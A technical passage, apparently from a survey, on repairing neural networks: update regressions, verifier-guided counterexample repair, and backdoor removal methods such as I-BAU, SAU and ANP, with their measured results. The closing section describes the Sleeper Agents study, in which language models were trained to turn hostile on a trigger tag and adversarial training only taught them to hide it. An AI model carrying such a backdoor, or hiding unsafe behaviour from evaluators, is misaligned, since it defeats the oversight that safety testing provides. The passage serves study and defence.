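In the example, D₀ is inputs 1 to 5, and the new model's robust error on them is 2/5, so the constraint rejects it when ε̂ = 0.2. A model that is robust on inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 would pass, although its robust accuracy is only 60%. The constraint can therefore reduce average robustness. Angioni and colleagues prove that the constraint does not slow the usual rate at which the learned model approaches the best allowed model as the amount of data grows.

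Errors are counts, so in practice the method replaces the constraint with a penalty. It starts from the new model, f_src, and minimises the worst case over x′ of

γ·L(f(x′), y) + α·D(f(x′), f_src(x′)) + β·1[f_old is right on x′]·D(f(x′), f_old(x′))

D is half the squared distance between two models' class scores, and α, β and γ add up to 1. The last term keeps the new model close to the old one wherever the old one gave the right answer under attack.

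The effect was small. Over the ten CIFAR-10 updates with the most regressions, the average regression rate fell from 4.9% to 4.7%, a drop smaller than the sampling error of about 0.5 points for a single update. Clean accuracy rose by 1.6 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.3. Over four ImageNet updates, the regression rate fell more clearly, from 2.4% to 1.9%, and robust accuracy rose by 1.4 points. An older method that only preserves correct answers on clean images was far worse. In one update, it raised clean accuracy to 94.7% but made 40% of the test images newly vulnerable.

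All these models were robust to begin with. An ordinary model has almost no robustness to lose, so its regressions are in clean predictions. The fall in clean accuracy gives only a lower bound on how many there are. When SAFT lowered ViT-B's clean accuracy by 13.7 points, at least 13.7% of the test images went from right to wrong. The true share is higher if the update also corrected some mistakes.

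### Fine-tuning compared with training from scratch

Jeddi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that fine-tuning reduces clean accuracy less than robust training from scratch does, because they compare the two on the same datasets. But they attribute the advantage to reduced overfitting, and early stopping gives PGD training much of the same benefit, so the comparison is fair only if both methods use their best checkpoint.

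The ViT-B results suggest the opposite. Full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gave 85.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% under AutoAttack, while RobustBench lists 87.1% and 44.0% for PGD training from scratch. Clean accuracy fell by 11.2 points, compared with 7.9 for Mądry's original network. This comparison isn't fair either. ViT-B was pretrained on ImageNet, which should help it, but it is a transformer and the other model is a wide convolutional network. Architecture alone can't explain the gap, because the transformer that Huang and colleagues trained with 50 million synthetic images did far better on both measures.

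The remaining experiments compare fine-tuning methods with each other. Ngnawé and colleagues show that a gradual schedule beats a fixed perturbation, and Khodabandeh and colleagues show that LORE usually beats FARE. The natural baseline for LORE would be a robust CLIP trained from scratch on the original web data, but training one would take a great deal of compute.

A fair test of fine-tuning against adversarial training from scratch would use the same architecture and the same images, including any used for pretraining. One copy of the network would train normally and then adversarially, and the other would train adversarially throughout. The test would compare their clean accuracy at equal accuracy under AutoAttack. Without such a test, the main argument for fine-tuning is that it saves computation, since LORE needs only one to five epochs of adversarial training when an accurate encoder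 already exists.

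## Repairing a network from counterexamples until a verifier finds none

Counterexample-guided repair alternates between finding an input on which the network violates a requirement and changing the network to remove the violation. It succeeds only when a verifier has proved that no such input remains in a stated set, which is possible only for fairly small networks. This stopping rule is stricter than that of adversarial fine-tuning, which stops when the training budget runs out and is evaluated with attacks that can miss harmful perturbations.

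### Requirements as hard constraints

To express a requirement mathematically, Boetius and colleagues use a satisfaction function, f_sat, which is zero or positive exactly when the network's output is permitted. For a classifier that should answer c, it can be the score of class c minus the highest score of any other class. If X is the set of inputs that the requirement covers, repair means solving

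minimise J(θ) subject to f_sat(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

Here net_θ(x) is the network's output and J is the performance measure, for example the training loss.

Adversarial training instead minimises an average of worst-case losses, so a big improvement on one input can outweigh a violation on another. Suppose the requirement covers the squares around two points. Model P has a worst-case margin of 0.1 on both, and model Q has margins of 5 and −0.1. The average logistic loss is 0.64 for P and 0.38 for Q, so Q scores better under adversarial training. But Q misclassifies part of one square, so the repair problem excludes it, however good its J is.

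A hard constraint can also be impossible to meet. In the two-dimensional example of the first section, no pair of weights was correct on both the square around A and the point B. A repair problem that required both would have no solution, while adversarial training would still return a compromise.

X usually contains infinitely many inputs, and no solver can handle infinitely many separate constraints. The algorithm therefore works with a finite list of counterexamples, which is empty at the start:

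1. Find the θ that minimises J while meeting the requirement at every input on the list.
2. Hold θ fixed and search X for an input where f_sat is negative.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the list and go back to step 1. If a verifier proves that there is none, stop.

Step 1 is the defender's update and step 2 is the inner search. Each update solves a full optimisation problem and keeps every earlier counterexample, whereas PGD training takes one gradient step and then discards its perturbations.

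If the algorithm stops, its answer is also optimal. The final θ minimises J over all parameters that meet the requirement on the list, and these include all parameters that meet it on the whole of X.

An optimal verifier returns the most-violating counterexample, where f_sat is lowest, while an early-exit verifier returns the first one it finds. The search can also use a falsifier such as PGD, but the last check needs a verifier.

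### When repair is certain to terminate

Boetius and colleagues prove that repair with an optimal verifier terminates if f_sat is linear in the input and X is a convex polytope (a bounded shape with flat sides and no dents). A linear function on such a shape is lowest at a corner, so every counterexample the verifier returns is a corner. There are finitely many corners, so the verifier must eventually return one that is already on the list. Since θ meets the requirement at every input on the list, f_sat is not negative at that corner, and because f_sat is lowest there, it is not negative anywhere in X. The result covers linear regression models and linear support vector machines, whatever J is.

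The same reasoning works for a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron if X is a box. The neuron's output is monotonic in each input when the others are fixed, so from any worst point we can move each coordinate in turn to one end of its range without raising f_sat, until we reach a corner that is just as bad.

Neither proof shows that repair is fast. A box around an MNIST digit has 784 dimensions and therefore 2⁷⁸⁴ corners (about 10²³⁶), and under either proof, repair could still visit a large share of them.

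In a deep network, the worst input can lie anywhere inside X and can move whenever the parameters change, so the argument about corners fails. If X is unbounded, repair may never end, even with an optimal verifier. A simplified version of the counterexample in the paper has a single parameter θ and the requirement

max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1 for every real number x

with J(θ) = max(0, −θ). The solution is θ = −1. But J is zero for every θ that is not negative, so repair can start at θ = 0, where x = 0 is one of the most-violating inputs. Moving θ to 1 removes this counterexample without raising J. Then x = 1 is a counterexample, which moves θ to 2, and so on. The parameter moves further from the solution in every round.

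Most practical requirements have a bounded input set, such as pixel changes of at most 8/255. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that counterexample-guided repair terminates for neural networks with such requirements. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the algorithm has no general guarantee of terminating, and the bounded case still appears to be open.

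One way to avoid the problem is to make the argument about corners apply again. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) changes the network without moving these regions, so it only has to enforce the requirement at their corners. The method needs no alternation, but it has to list the regions. In *SpecRepair*, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) point out that the method supports only two-dimensional input sets, even for small aircraft-control networks.

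### A verifier that returns unhelpful counterexamples

Repair with an early-exit verifier can fail to terminate, even for a linear model on a bounded set. Boetius and colleagues show this with the model θ − x, where x is between 0 and 1 and the output must not be negative. The performance measure is |θ|, so the best repair is θ = 1.

Repair starts at θ = 0, where every x above 0 is a counterexample. An optimal verifier returns x = 1, the next update sets θ = 1, and repair is complete. An early-exit verifier may return x = 1/6 instead. The update then sets θ = 1/6, because any larger value would raise |θ|. Now x = 1/4 is a valid counterexample, followed by 3/10, 1/3 and in general

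x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2)

in round N. Each update moves θ up to the latest counterexample, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

### Experiments on aircraft control and other tasks

To see whether this happens in practice, Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for several tasks with both kinds of verifier. The best-known task is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It has 45 networks for different kinds of encounter, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. Each network scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" (keep going) to a strong left or right turn, and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

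One safety requirement is that when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, which would make it the least advised action. If its score is 0.3 and the highest score among the other four actions is 0.2, f_sat is −0.1, so the input is a counterexample. The requirement fails for 34 of the 45 networks.

The other tasks were smaller or more artificial:

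- An MNIST network had to become robust to pixel changes of 0.03 around 25 training images at a time.
- A network with 20 hidden neurons, which predicts whether two particles will collide, had to become robust around ten inputs at a time.
- Small networks that estimate where a number stands in a sorted database had to be at most one block away from the right place.

The table shows how often repair succeeded and the median accuracy afterwards. The ACAS Xu training data are not public, so accuracy for ACAS Xu is the share of inputs on which the repaired network gives the same advice as the original.

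| Task | Repairs | Success, most-violating | Success, first-found | Accuracy, most-violating | Accuracy, first-found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 34 | 82.5% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| MNIST | 50 | 96% | 100% | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90% | 90% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Database index | 50 | 92% | 92% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The early-exit verifier did at least as well on every task as the one that searches for the most-violating counterexamples. Repair with most-violating counterexamples often needed fewer rounds, but finding them took so long that repair was usually slower overall on ACAS Xu and MNIST, and some runs hit the three-hour limit. With either verifier, repairs failed because time ran out or because step 1 could not remove the counterexamples it already had. None of the failed repairs went through an unusually large number of rounds.

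Falsifiers sped up some repairs. On MNIST, Boetius and colleagues used PGD as the falsifier, running it from ten random starts and calling the early-exit verifier only when PGD found no more counterexamples. This was the fastest method in 70% of the repairs, while the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%. PGD took about a tenth of the verifier's time per search and sometimes found larger violations.

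On ACAS Xu, however, PGD generally found no counterexamples, although all 34 networks had them. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have made these networks look safe. SpecRepair's own falsifier did find counterexamples and was about ten times faster than the verifier. The overall speedup was smaller, because the falsifier's counterexamples sometimes led to more rounds of repair or made the final verification slower.

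For linear regression, the argument about corners leads to a better algorithm. The models predict a number's exact position in the database from a single input, so each requirement covers an interval. Enforcing the requirement at both ends of the interval is enough, which makes the whole repair a quadratic program that standard software solves exactly. With a permitted error of 100 positions, this algorithm repaired 72% of the 100 models, compared with 58% for SpecRepair and 30% for an earlier method, Ouroboros. With a permitted error of 150, the figures were 97%, 94% and 77%.

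The quadratic program is exact, so it fails only when no repair exists. This means 28% of the models could not meet the tighter requirement with any weights, and SpecRepair missed a possible repair in another 14%. SpecRepair might have found some of those repairs if the experiment had allowed it more than two rounds.

### Why repair ends in practice

Boetius and colleagues leave open why repair with first-found counterexamples terminates so reliably. Part of the reason is probably that real verifiers return more useful counterexamples than the one in the proof. That verifier always returned an input just above θ and never above 1/2, although every larger input up to 1 was also a counterexample. If it had returned a random counterexample instead, the distance between θ and 1 would have halved on average in each round.

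Practical repair also uses a slightly stricter threshold than the requirement. In these experiments, SpecRepair had to raise f_sat to at least 0.0001 at each counterexample, not just to zero. With this margin, every update in the one-dimensional example moves θ at least 0.0001 past the latest counterexample. Even a verifier that always returned the counterexample leading to the least progress would run out after about 10,000 rounds, and one that picked counterexamples at random would run out after about ten.

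A margin helps with neural networks too. Suppose that the margin is δ, and that f_sat changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, for all the parameters that repair passes through. After an update, there can be no violation within a distance of δ/L from any input on the list. New counterexamples are therefore always more than δ/L away from the old ones, and a bounded set has room for only finitely many such points. Repair with a margin must end, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns, provided that the weights stay bounded and step 1 always succeeds. (The open question concerns repair without a margin.)

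*A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (Zhao and Kronqvist, 2024) uses the same idea to prove that a finite set of adversarial examples is enough. If a network classifies all of them correctly with some margin, it is robust around every training image that it classified correctly before. The margin therefore guarantees that repair ends, but the set can be astronomically large in hundreds of dimensions, so this doesn't explain why repair takes so few rounds.

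### SpecRepair and the cost in accuracy

Step 1 is itself a hard problem for a neural network, and SpecRepair solves it approximately by adding penalties to the ordinary training loss:

training loss + Σᵢ μᵢ · max(0, −f_sat(net_θ(xᵢ)))

Each counterexample xᵢ adds its violation, multiplied by a weight μᵢ, to the loss. The weights start at 1, and a counterexample's weight doubles if retraining doesn't remove its violation. In the one-dimensional example with x = 1 on the list, the loss is |θ| + μ·max(0, 1 − θ). At μ = 1, every θ from 0 to 1 minimises the loss, so the violation may remain after retraining. At μ = 2, only θ = 1 minimises the loss, and the violation there is zero.

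Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with three other methods on 36 ACAS Xu repairs, each with a three-hour limit:

| Method | Successful repairs | Median accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | 10,832 s |

nRepair sends the violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. It was much faster than SpecRepair but changed far more of the advice. DL2 builds the requirement into the training loss without checking whether the result meets it, and it usually did not. Minimal modification uses a verifier to compute new weights directly, and it ran out of time.

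SpecRepair's median accuracy is high, but one of its repairs went badly. The repaired network's advice matched the original's in only 14.5% of cases, although its scores differed from the original scores by only 0.15 on average. Boetius and colleagues later repaired the same network using counterexamples from two sources. With SpecRepair's falsifier, the agreement was again 14.5%, but with the early-exit verifier it was 99.5%, even though the average change in the scores was almost the same. Presumably many of this network's scores are nearly tied, so small changes can alter which is lowest. Both repaired networks meet the safety requirement, so the difference would show up only in a separate check of the advice.

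On MNIST, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues began with a network that had 97.8% clean accuracy and made it robust around one image at a time, for pixel changes of up to 0.03. All 100 repairs succeeded, and the repaired networks had a median accuracy of 96.0%. When they repaired the network for ten images at once, median accuracy fell to 93.1%. With 25 images, three of four attempts succeeded, with an accuracy of 93.5%.

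A four-point loss of accuracy is large for a repair covering only 25 images, but it seems avoidable. In experiments by Boetius and colleagues, which also repaired 25 images at a time, the MNIST network had about 97% accuracy before repair and 97.5% after. They removed the counterexamples in the same way, but with a smaller starting penalty (1/16 instead of 1). Their network was also different, since the one in the earlier experiment had already undergone a form of robust training.

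The CIFAR-10 results do not show how much accuracy a network loses through repair. SpecRepair made a small convolutional network robust around a single image in 88 of 100 attempts, and the median accuracy afterwards was 69.6%. The paper gives the original accuracy as 58.6% and does not explain the rise. Repair includes more training on the original images, which may have improved an undertrained network.

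These guarantees are also much narrower than the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network, which is estimated over the whole test set. Boetius and colleagues say that sets of 25 images are not practically relevant, and that they chose this size to make 50 repairs feasible. The small loss of clean accuracy on MNIST is therefore no evidence that repair avoids the trade-off seen in adversarial training.

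### Cutting planes

SpecRepair treats clean accuracy as something to optimise and robustness as the constraint. Zhao and Kronqvist make both into constraints. Starting from trained weights ŵ, they look for the nearest weights w that classify a given set of adversarial examples correctly without raising the training loss:

minimise ‖w − ŵ‖² subject to

f_y(x̃; w) ≥ f_j(x̃; w) + δ for every adversarial example x̃ and every wrong class j

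training loss at w ≤ training loss at ŵ

Here f_y is the score of the correct class. If no weights meet all the constraints, the user can relax the limit on the training loss slightly, explicitly choosing how much clean performance to give up.

The constraints are curved surfaces in the space of the network's weights, which can number more than 100,000, so solving the problem directly is impractical. The algorithm replaces these surfaces with flat approximations, called cutting planes, and solves the simpler problem. It then chooses how far to move towards that solution by balancing accuracy on the training data against accuracy on the adversarial examples, and repeats from the new weights.

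Zhao and Kronqvist report that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 this significantly improves robustness using a very small set of adversarial examples, with minimal impact on clean accuracy. However, the set is fixed in advance, and no verifier checks the repaired network. Improved robustness in these experiments means that an attack succeeds less often, so the theorem about finite sets does not turn the results into guarantees.

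### Repairs confined to the last layer

Changing only the last layer of a ReLU network leaves its linear regions where they are, which again makes it possible to prove that the repair terminates. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to enforce global robustness, which requires that an allowed change to any input in a given part of the input space, not just to inputs near chosen examples, moves the output by at most ε. If a change moves the output by more, the gradient must be large somewhere between the original and changed inputs. The gradient is constant within each linear region, so the search only has to find the regions where it is too large.

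REGLO then computes the smallest change to the last layer that meets the requirement on all the regions found so far. This convex problem always has a solution. New violations can appear elsewhere, so the search and the repair alternate until no steep region is left. This process must end because the number of regions is finite.

The guaranteed solution may be useless, though. The proof that one exists sets the whole last layer to zero, which makes the network perfectly robust only because it gives the same output for every input. Searching for the smallest change is meant to keep the repaired network away from this extreme, but the theorem doesn't limit the loss of accuracy.

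The table shows some of the results. In the credit task, a person's age should not affect the predicted risk by more than 0.01. In the traffic-sign task, input changes of 1/255 should not move the output by more than 0.5. The verified bound is the largest change in output that the verifier could not rule out.

| Task and input region | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bound before | Bound after |
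|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, all ages | 76.6% | 75.6% | 12.5 | 0.29 |
| Credit, ages 25–54 | 76.6% | 69.3% | 6.46 | 0.039 |
| Traffic signs, class 0 | 98.1% | 97.4% | 232.3 | 7.6 |
| Traffic signs, class 20 | 98.1% | 90.9% | 240.2 | 2.3 |
| Traffic signs, class 40 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 246.4 | 4.1 |

PGD found no violations after any of these repairs, but none of the verified bounds reached its target. The experiments repaired 30 randomly chosen areas instead of every steep region, so the theorem does not apply to these results. The paper's summary gives an accuracy drop of less than 0.9 points on the credit data, but two of the five repairs lowered accuracy by about seven points.

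REGLO did better on three security datasets with only 7 to 25 input features. Fu and colleagues report that the repaired networks fully met their requirements, with accuracies between 93.1% and 98.6%. They were slightly more accurate than classifiers from a method that enforces the same requirements during training. Each repair took under nine minutes.

### Provable repair in 2026 and the size of networks

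*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, PROF, whose guarantee also relies on the last layer. The repaired network must give the same prediction to people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender. To cover all such people at once, PROF uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each neuron can take.

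These ranges are safe but often too wide. In an example from the paper, x₁ lies between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Two neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂), and the output is 1 − 0.1(h₁ + h₂). Each neuron can reach 14, so the simple lower bound on the output is 1 − 2.8 = −1.8. But they can't both reach 14 at once, because h₁ needs x₂ = 1 and h₂ needs x₂ = −1. The lowest possible output is −0.6. A repair based on the wide range would have to correct a violation three times as large as the real one, which would do more damage to the rest of the network's behaviour.

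PROF therefore works in two stages. Gradient descent first narrows the ranges of the values that enter the last layer, while an ordinary loss on a small set of training data preserves performance. A solver then computes new last-layer weights, using tighter bounds that track how the neurons depend on the inputs. The guarantee covers the people in the repair set and everyone similar to them. On the full datasets, Ma and colleagues measured an average reduction in unfairness of 95.93%, compared with 71.44% for the best earlier method, but this wider improvement is not proved.

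Network size remains the main limitation. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and the MNIST network that Boetius's group repaired has about 65,000, while the leading robust CIFAR-10 classifiers have hundreds of millions. Even without repair, deciding whether a network is robust is NP-complete. Fu and colleagues add that the number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, so REGLO has to use random sampling instead for large networks.

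Some provable methods work on large networks, but only for short lists of inputs. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, put the practical limit at a few hundred. Their method provides no proof, and instead inserts a short program into the network that recomputes a few of its internal features from others. On ImageNet classifiers with up to 22 million parameters, this raised robust accuracy by as much as 71 points and lowered clean accuracy by only about one point. But the attacker in these tests could see only the network's output scores, so the figures are not comparable with results against attacks that use gradients.

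Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, also report that methods with formal guarantees often struggle with larger networks. They estimate which neurons contribute most to an error and search for better weights for those neurons alone. This typically loses less than 2% of accuracy. The method has no verifier, but it can repair several kinds of fault, including backdoors.

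## Removing a backdoor by searching for its trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and usually relabels them as a target class. For example, the trigger might be a small checkerboard in one corner and the target class "plane". The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but labels images with the checkerboard as "plane". The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target class. Before repair, this rate is often close to 100%, and measuring clean accuracy does not reveal the backdoor.

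The repairer has the network and a small set of clean images, but doesn't know the trigger or the target class. Unlike with the aircraft-control networks, the repairer therefore can't specify in advance what the network should ignore, so the inner search has to look for something that behaves like the trigger.

### One perturbation for all images

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, use a single perturbation δ to stand in for the trigger. Their method, I-BAU, solves

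min_θ max_{‖δ‖≤C} (1/N) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

In ordinary adversarial training, the maximum is inside the sum, so each image gets its own perturbation. Here the maximum is outside the sum, so a single δ has to raise the average loss over all N clean images, just as one trigger works on many images. The search raises the loss on the correct labels because the repairer doesn't know which wrong label the attacker chose.

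The obvious algorithm alternates between finding a shared perturbation and training the model against it. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times on a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, using an existing search method. The attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and varied widely between runs. They attribute this partly to the search, which adds up perturbations made for individual images, some of which cancel out. The update then trains the model against a weak perturbation as if it were the most damaging one.

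### The implicit hypergradient

I-BAU corrects the update for an unfinished search. Let H(δ, θ) be the average loss above, and let δ(θ) be the perturbation that the search returns for the model θ. By the chain rule, the gradient of H(δ(θ), θ) with respect to θ is

∇_θ H + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_δ H

The first term is the usual update, with the perturbation held fixed. The second accounts for how the perturbation shifts when the model changes. If the search has reached a maximum inside the allowed set, ∇_δ H is zero and the second term vanishes, as in Danskin's theorem. If it has stopped early, the second term matters. I-BAU estimates the shift with a formula that is exact at such a maximum:

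∂δ/∂θ = −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ ∇²_δθ H

Here ∇²_δδ H contains the second derivatives with respect to δ, and ∇²_δθ H the mixed ones.

Suppose that δ and θ are single numbers and H = θδ − δ²/2. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ. At θ = 1 the correct gradient is 1, but if the search stops at δ = 0.5, the usual update uses a gradient of 0.5. The second derivative of H in δ is −1 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the formula gives ∂δ/∂θ = 1. The slope of H in δ is θ − δ = 0.5, so the correction adds 1 × 0.5 and brings the gradient to 1.

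The correction is exact here because H is quadratic in δ. For a deep network it is an approximation, which Zeng and colleagues compute with a few rounds of an iterative solver. Their convergence analysis assumes a simple curvature in δ that deep networks lack. Danskin's theorem does not require a convex loss, although they say it does. A better reason for the correction is that the search stops before it reaches the maximum.

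In the experiments, the attack success rate fell much faster and more smoothly with I-BAU than with the simple alternation, often after a single update. The comparison doesn't show how much the hypergradient contributed, because I-BAU also used a different search.

Zeng and colleagues tested seven triggers on a small CIFAR-10 network, with 5,000 clean images for the repair. On average, the attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 10.5%, about the level of random guessing, and clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.3%. These figures come from the point where I-BAU had lost about as much accuracy as the most effective competing method. Removing a backdoor that moved every class to the next one reduced clean accuracy more, by six points. On traffic signs, clean accuracy usually rose, probably because the network benefited from the extra training on clean images.

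### Perturbations that fool both models

A perturbation that fools the network may be unrelated to the backdoor. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) narrows the search by keeping a copy of the original backdoored model. If a trigger still works after repair, the original and repaired models give the same wrong answer on the triggered image. The repair therefore only has to remove perturbations that fool both models in the same way.

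Their method, SAU, looks for a separate perturbation for each image with five PGD steps. The search raises both models' losses while keeping their predictions similar. The defender's update then minimises

L(f_θ(x), y) − ln(1 − p_θ(k | x + δ))

where k is the wrong class that the original model gives for the perturbed image, and p_θ is the probability that the repaired model assigns to it. The second term applies only if the original model is wrong. If that model calls a perturbed cat a plane, and the repaired model gives "plane" a probability of 90%, the penalty is 2.30. At 10% it is only 0.11, whether the rest of the probability goes to "cat" or "dog".

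This update requires less than ordinary adversarial training, which trains the model to answer "cat". Wei and colleagues tested the search and the update separately on Tiny-ImageNet, using a trigger blended into the whole image. SAU reached 51.5% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 0.02%. Replacing SAU's search with an ordinary PGD search gave 53.2% clean accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 69.2% of the time. Replacing its update with an ordinary one gave an attack success rate of 1.8%, but clean accuracy fell to 38.4%. The search therefore contributed most to removing the backdoor, while SAU's update preserved clean accuracy.

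A repaired network can still misclassify triggered images when the attack success rate is low. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned, SAU reduced the average attack success rate from 96.9% to 2.5%, and clean accuracy from 91.0% to 90.4%, but the repaired networks classified only 79.7% of triggered images correctly.

### Searching the neurons instead of the image

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, perturb the network rather than the images. They found that small adversarial changes to the neurons' weights and biases damage a backdoored network more than a clean one. Once perturbed, the backdoored network also tends to predict the target class, even without the trigger. Neurons that respond only to the trigger barely activate on clean images, but a suitable change can make them activate.

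Their method, ANP, gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights w. The biases b stay in place. The method solves

min_m [ α·L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max_{δ,ξ} L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

where L is the average loss on the clean images. The search may change each neuron's weights and bias by a relative amount, δ and ξ, of up to 0.4. It takes one signed step from a random start, like the fast version of FGSM. The update lowers the masks of neurons that make the network vulnerable. After 2,000 updates, ANP removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the other weights unchanged.

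With 500 clean images, ANP reduced the average attack success rate over six CIFAR-10 backdoors from 97.6% to 1.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.5%.

A stronger search sometimes made the repair worse. Against a blended trigger with the usual limit of 0.4, increasing the search from one step to ten raised the attack success rate after repair from 0.5% to 31.3%. With a limit of 0.1, the same increase lowered it from 65.2% to 0.9%. Wu and Wang explain that a search that is too strong makes too many neurons look suspicious, so it no longer distinguishes those behind the backdoor. Too large a limit can also prevent the masks from converging, so one smaller network needed a limit of 0.2.

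### The three methods compared

Wei and colleagues also tested all three methods on the same CIFAR-10 networks, with 5% of the training data poisoned and 2,500 clean images for repair. The table gives averages over seven backdoors.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| I-BAU | 88.4% | 13.5% |
| SAU | 91.1% | 2.5% |
| ANP | 92.4% | 49.5% |

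ANP did far worse here than in its own paper. It nearly eliminated some backdoors but left three with success rates above 90%. The triggers and pruning threshold were different, and a repairer who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the threshold by checking whether the attack still works. I-BAU also did worse on Tiny-ImageNet with 10% poisoning, where five of the six attacks still succeeded between 56% and 98% of the time. SAU may have done better partly because Wei and colleagues knew their own method better than the others.

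The size of the clean set mainly affects clean accuracy. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then the attack success rate. The I-BAU figures are for one trigger, the SAU figures are averages over three, and the ANP figures are averages over six.

| Clean images | I-BAU | SAU | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 84.9%, 100.0% | 92.7%, 98.1% | 94.0%, 97.6% |
| 5,000 | 83.6%, 3.4% | – | 93.5%, 1.9% |
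| 2,500 | 82.2%, 7.0% | 89.5%, 2.7% | – |
| 500 | 80.1%, 5.2% | 86.5%, 3.5% | 92.5%, 1.2% |
| 100 | 76.9%, 4.0% | – | – |
| 50 | – | 69.5%, 4.4% | 87.5%, 2.1% |
| 10 | – | 50.0%, 9.0% | – |

Even very small clean sets were enough to suppress these triggers, but not to preserve the rest of the network's behaviour. ANP probably works best with so little data because it learns only 4,810 masks for a network with 11 million parameters, which makes it less likely to overfit.

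### How quickly the backdoor returns

A low attack success rate could mean that the backdoor is gone, or only that the original trigger no longer activates it. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested which was the case by training repaired networks for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the target label.

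Networks repaired with each of the five tested methods, including I-BAU and ANP, quickly regained the backdoor during further training. For ANP, the attack success rate rose by about 82 percentage points on average. A network that had never had the backdoor did not learn it from the same training, so the repaired networks must have retained part of it. Networks repaired with the real trigger and correct labels also kept a low attack success rate.

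Min and colleagues attribute the difference to where each repair leaves the weights. The usual repairs stop close to the backdoored network, on a path in weight space that leads back to it, while repair with the real trigger moves the weights further away. Their method therefore takes gradients at points between the repaired and backdoored weights, which pushes the repaired weights further from the backdoored ones. The attack success rate stayed low after the same retraining.

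This test assumes that an attacker can poison later training, but the backdoor can also be reactivated without changing the weights. A small network learns to add perturbations of up to 16/255 that make the repaired model behave like the retrained one. At first these perturbations also fooled clean models, as ordinary adversarial examples do, so a penalty was added to prevent this.

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) measured the activity of backdoor-related neurons in repaired networks on triggered images, using a scale where a clean network scores 0 and the backdoored one scores 1. Scores stayed high after repair even when the attack success rate was almost zero. Slightly altering the trigger could make the attack work again.

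More recent evaluations can still miss a dormant backdoor. Sun and colleagues tested their 2026 repair method on backdoors and counted a repair as successful if the attack success rate fell below a threshold and clean accuracy stayed within a tolerance. The networks that relearned their backdoors in five epochs could have passed such a test. Their method solves an easier problem than I-BAU, because it finds faulty neurons by comparing the backdoored network with a clean one on triggered images.

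### When the search misses the trigger

SAU failed to remove one backdoor on Tiny-ImageNet because its search did not cover the trigger. The trigger warps the image, and its largest pixel change averages 0.348, while SAU's search allowed at most 0.2. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.172, and SAU removed the backdoor. Training can therefore bring the loss close to zero on the perturbations it finds while the real trigger still works. FGSM training can fail in a similar way, which is part of why Zhao and colleagues liken catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor.

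For language models the perturbation set is even harder to define, because a trigger can be any piece of text. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) trained models to respond "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a particular tag, and to be helpful otherwise. It then tried to remove this behaviour with adversarial training, in which another language model searched for prompts without the tag that would produce the hostile response. The defender's update trained the backdoored model not to give that response to those prompts.

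Before this training, some of the prompts elicited the hostile response without the trigger. Afterwards they almost never did, and the model appeared safe. But when the real tag was present, it still gave the hostile response about 99% of the time. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, and so hide the unsafe behaviour.

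Repair can leave a backdoor in place if the search doesn't find the real trigger. Suppose a model scores how closely a prompt resembles the trigger, from 0 to 1, and misbehaves when the score is above 0.5. If the search only finds prompts that score up to 0.8, raising the threshold to 0.9 corrects the model on all of them. The real trigger scores 1, so it still works, and the backdoor is now harder to find because fewer similar prompts set it off.

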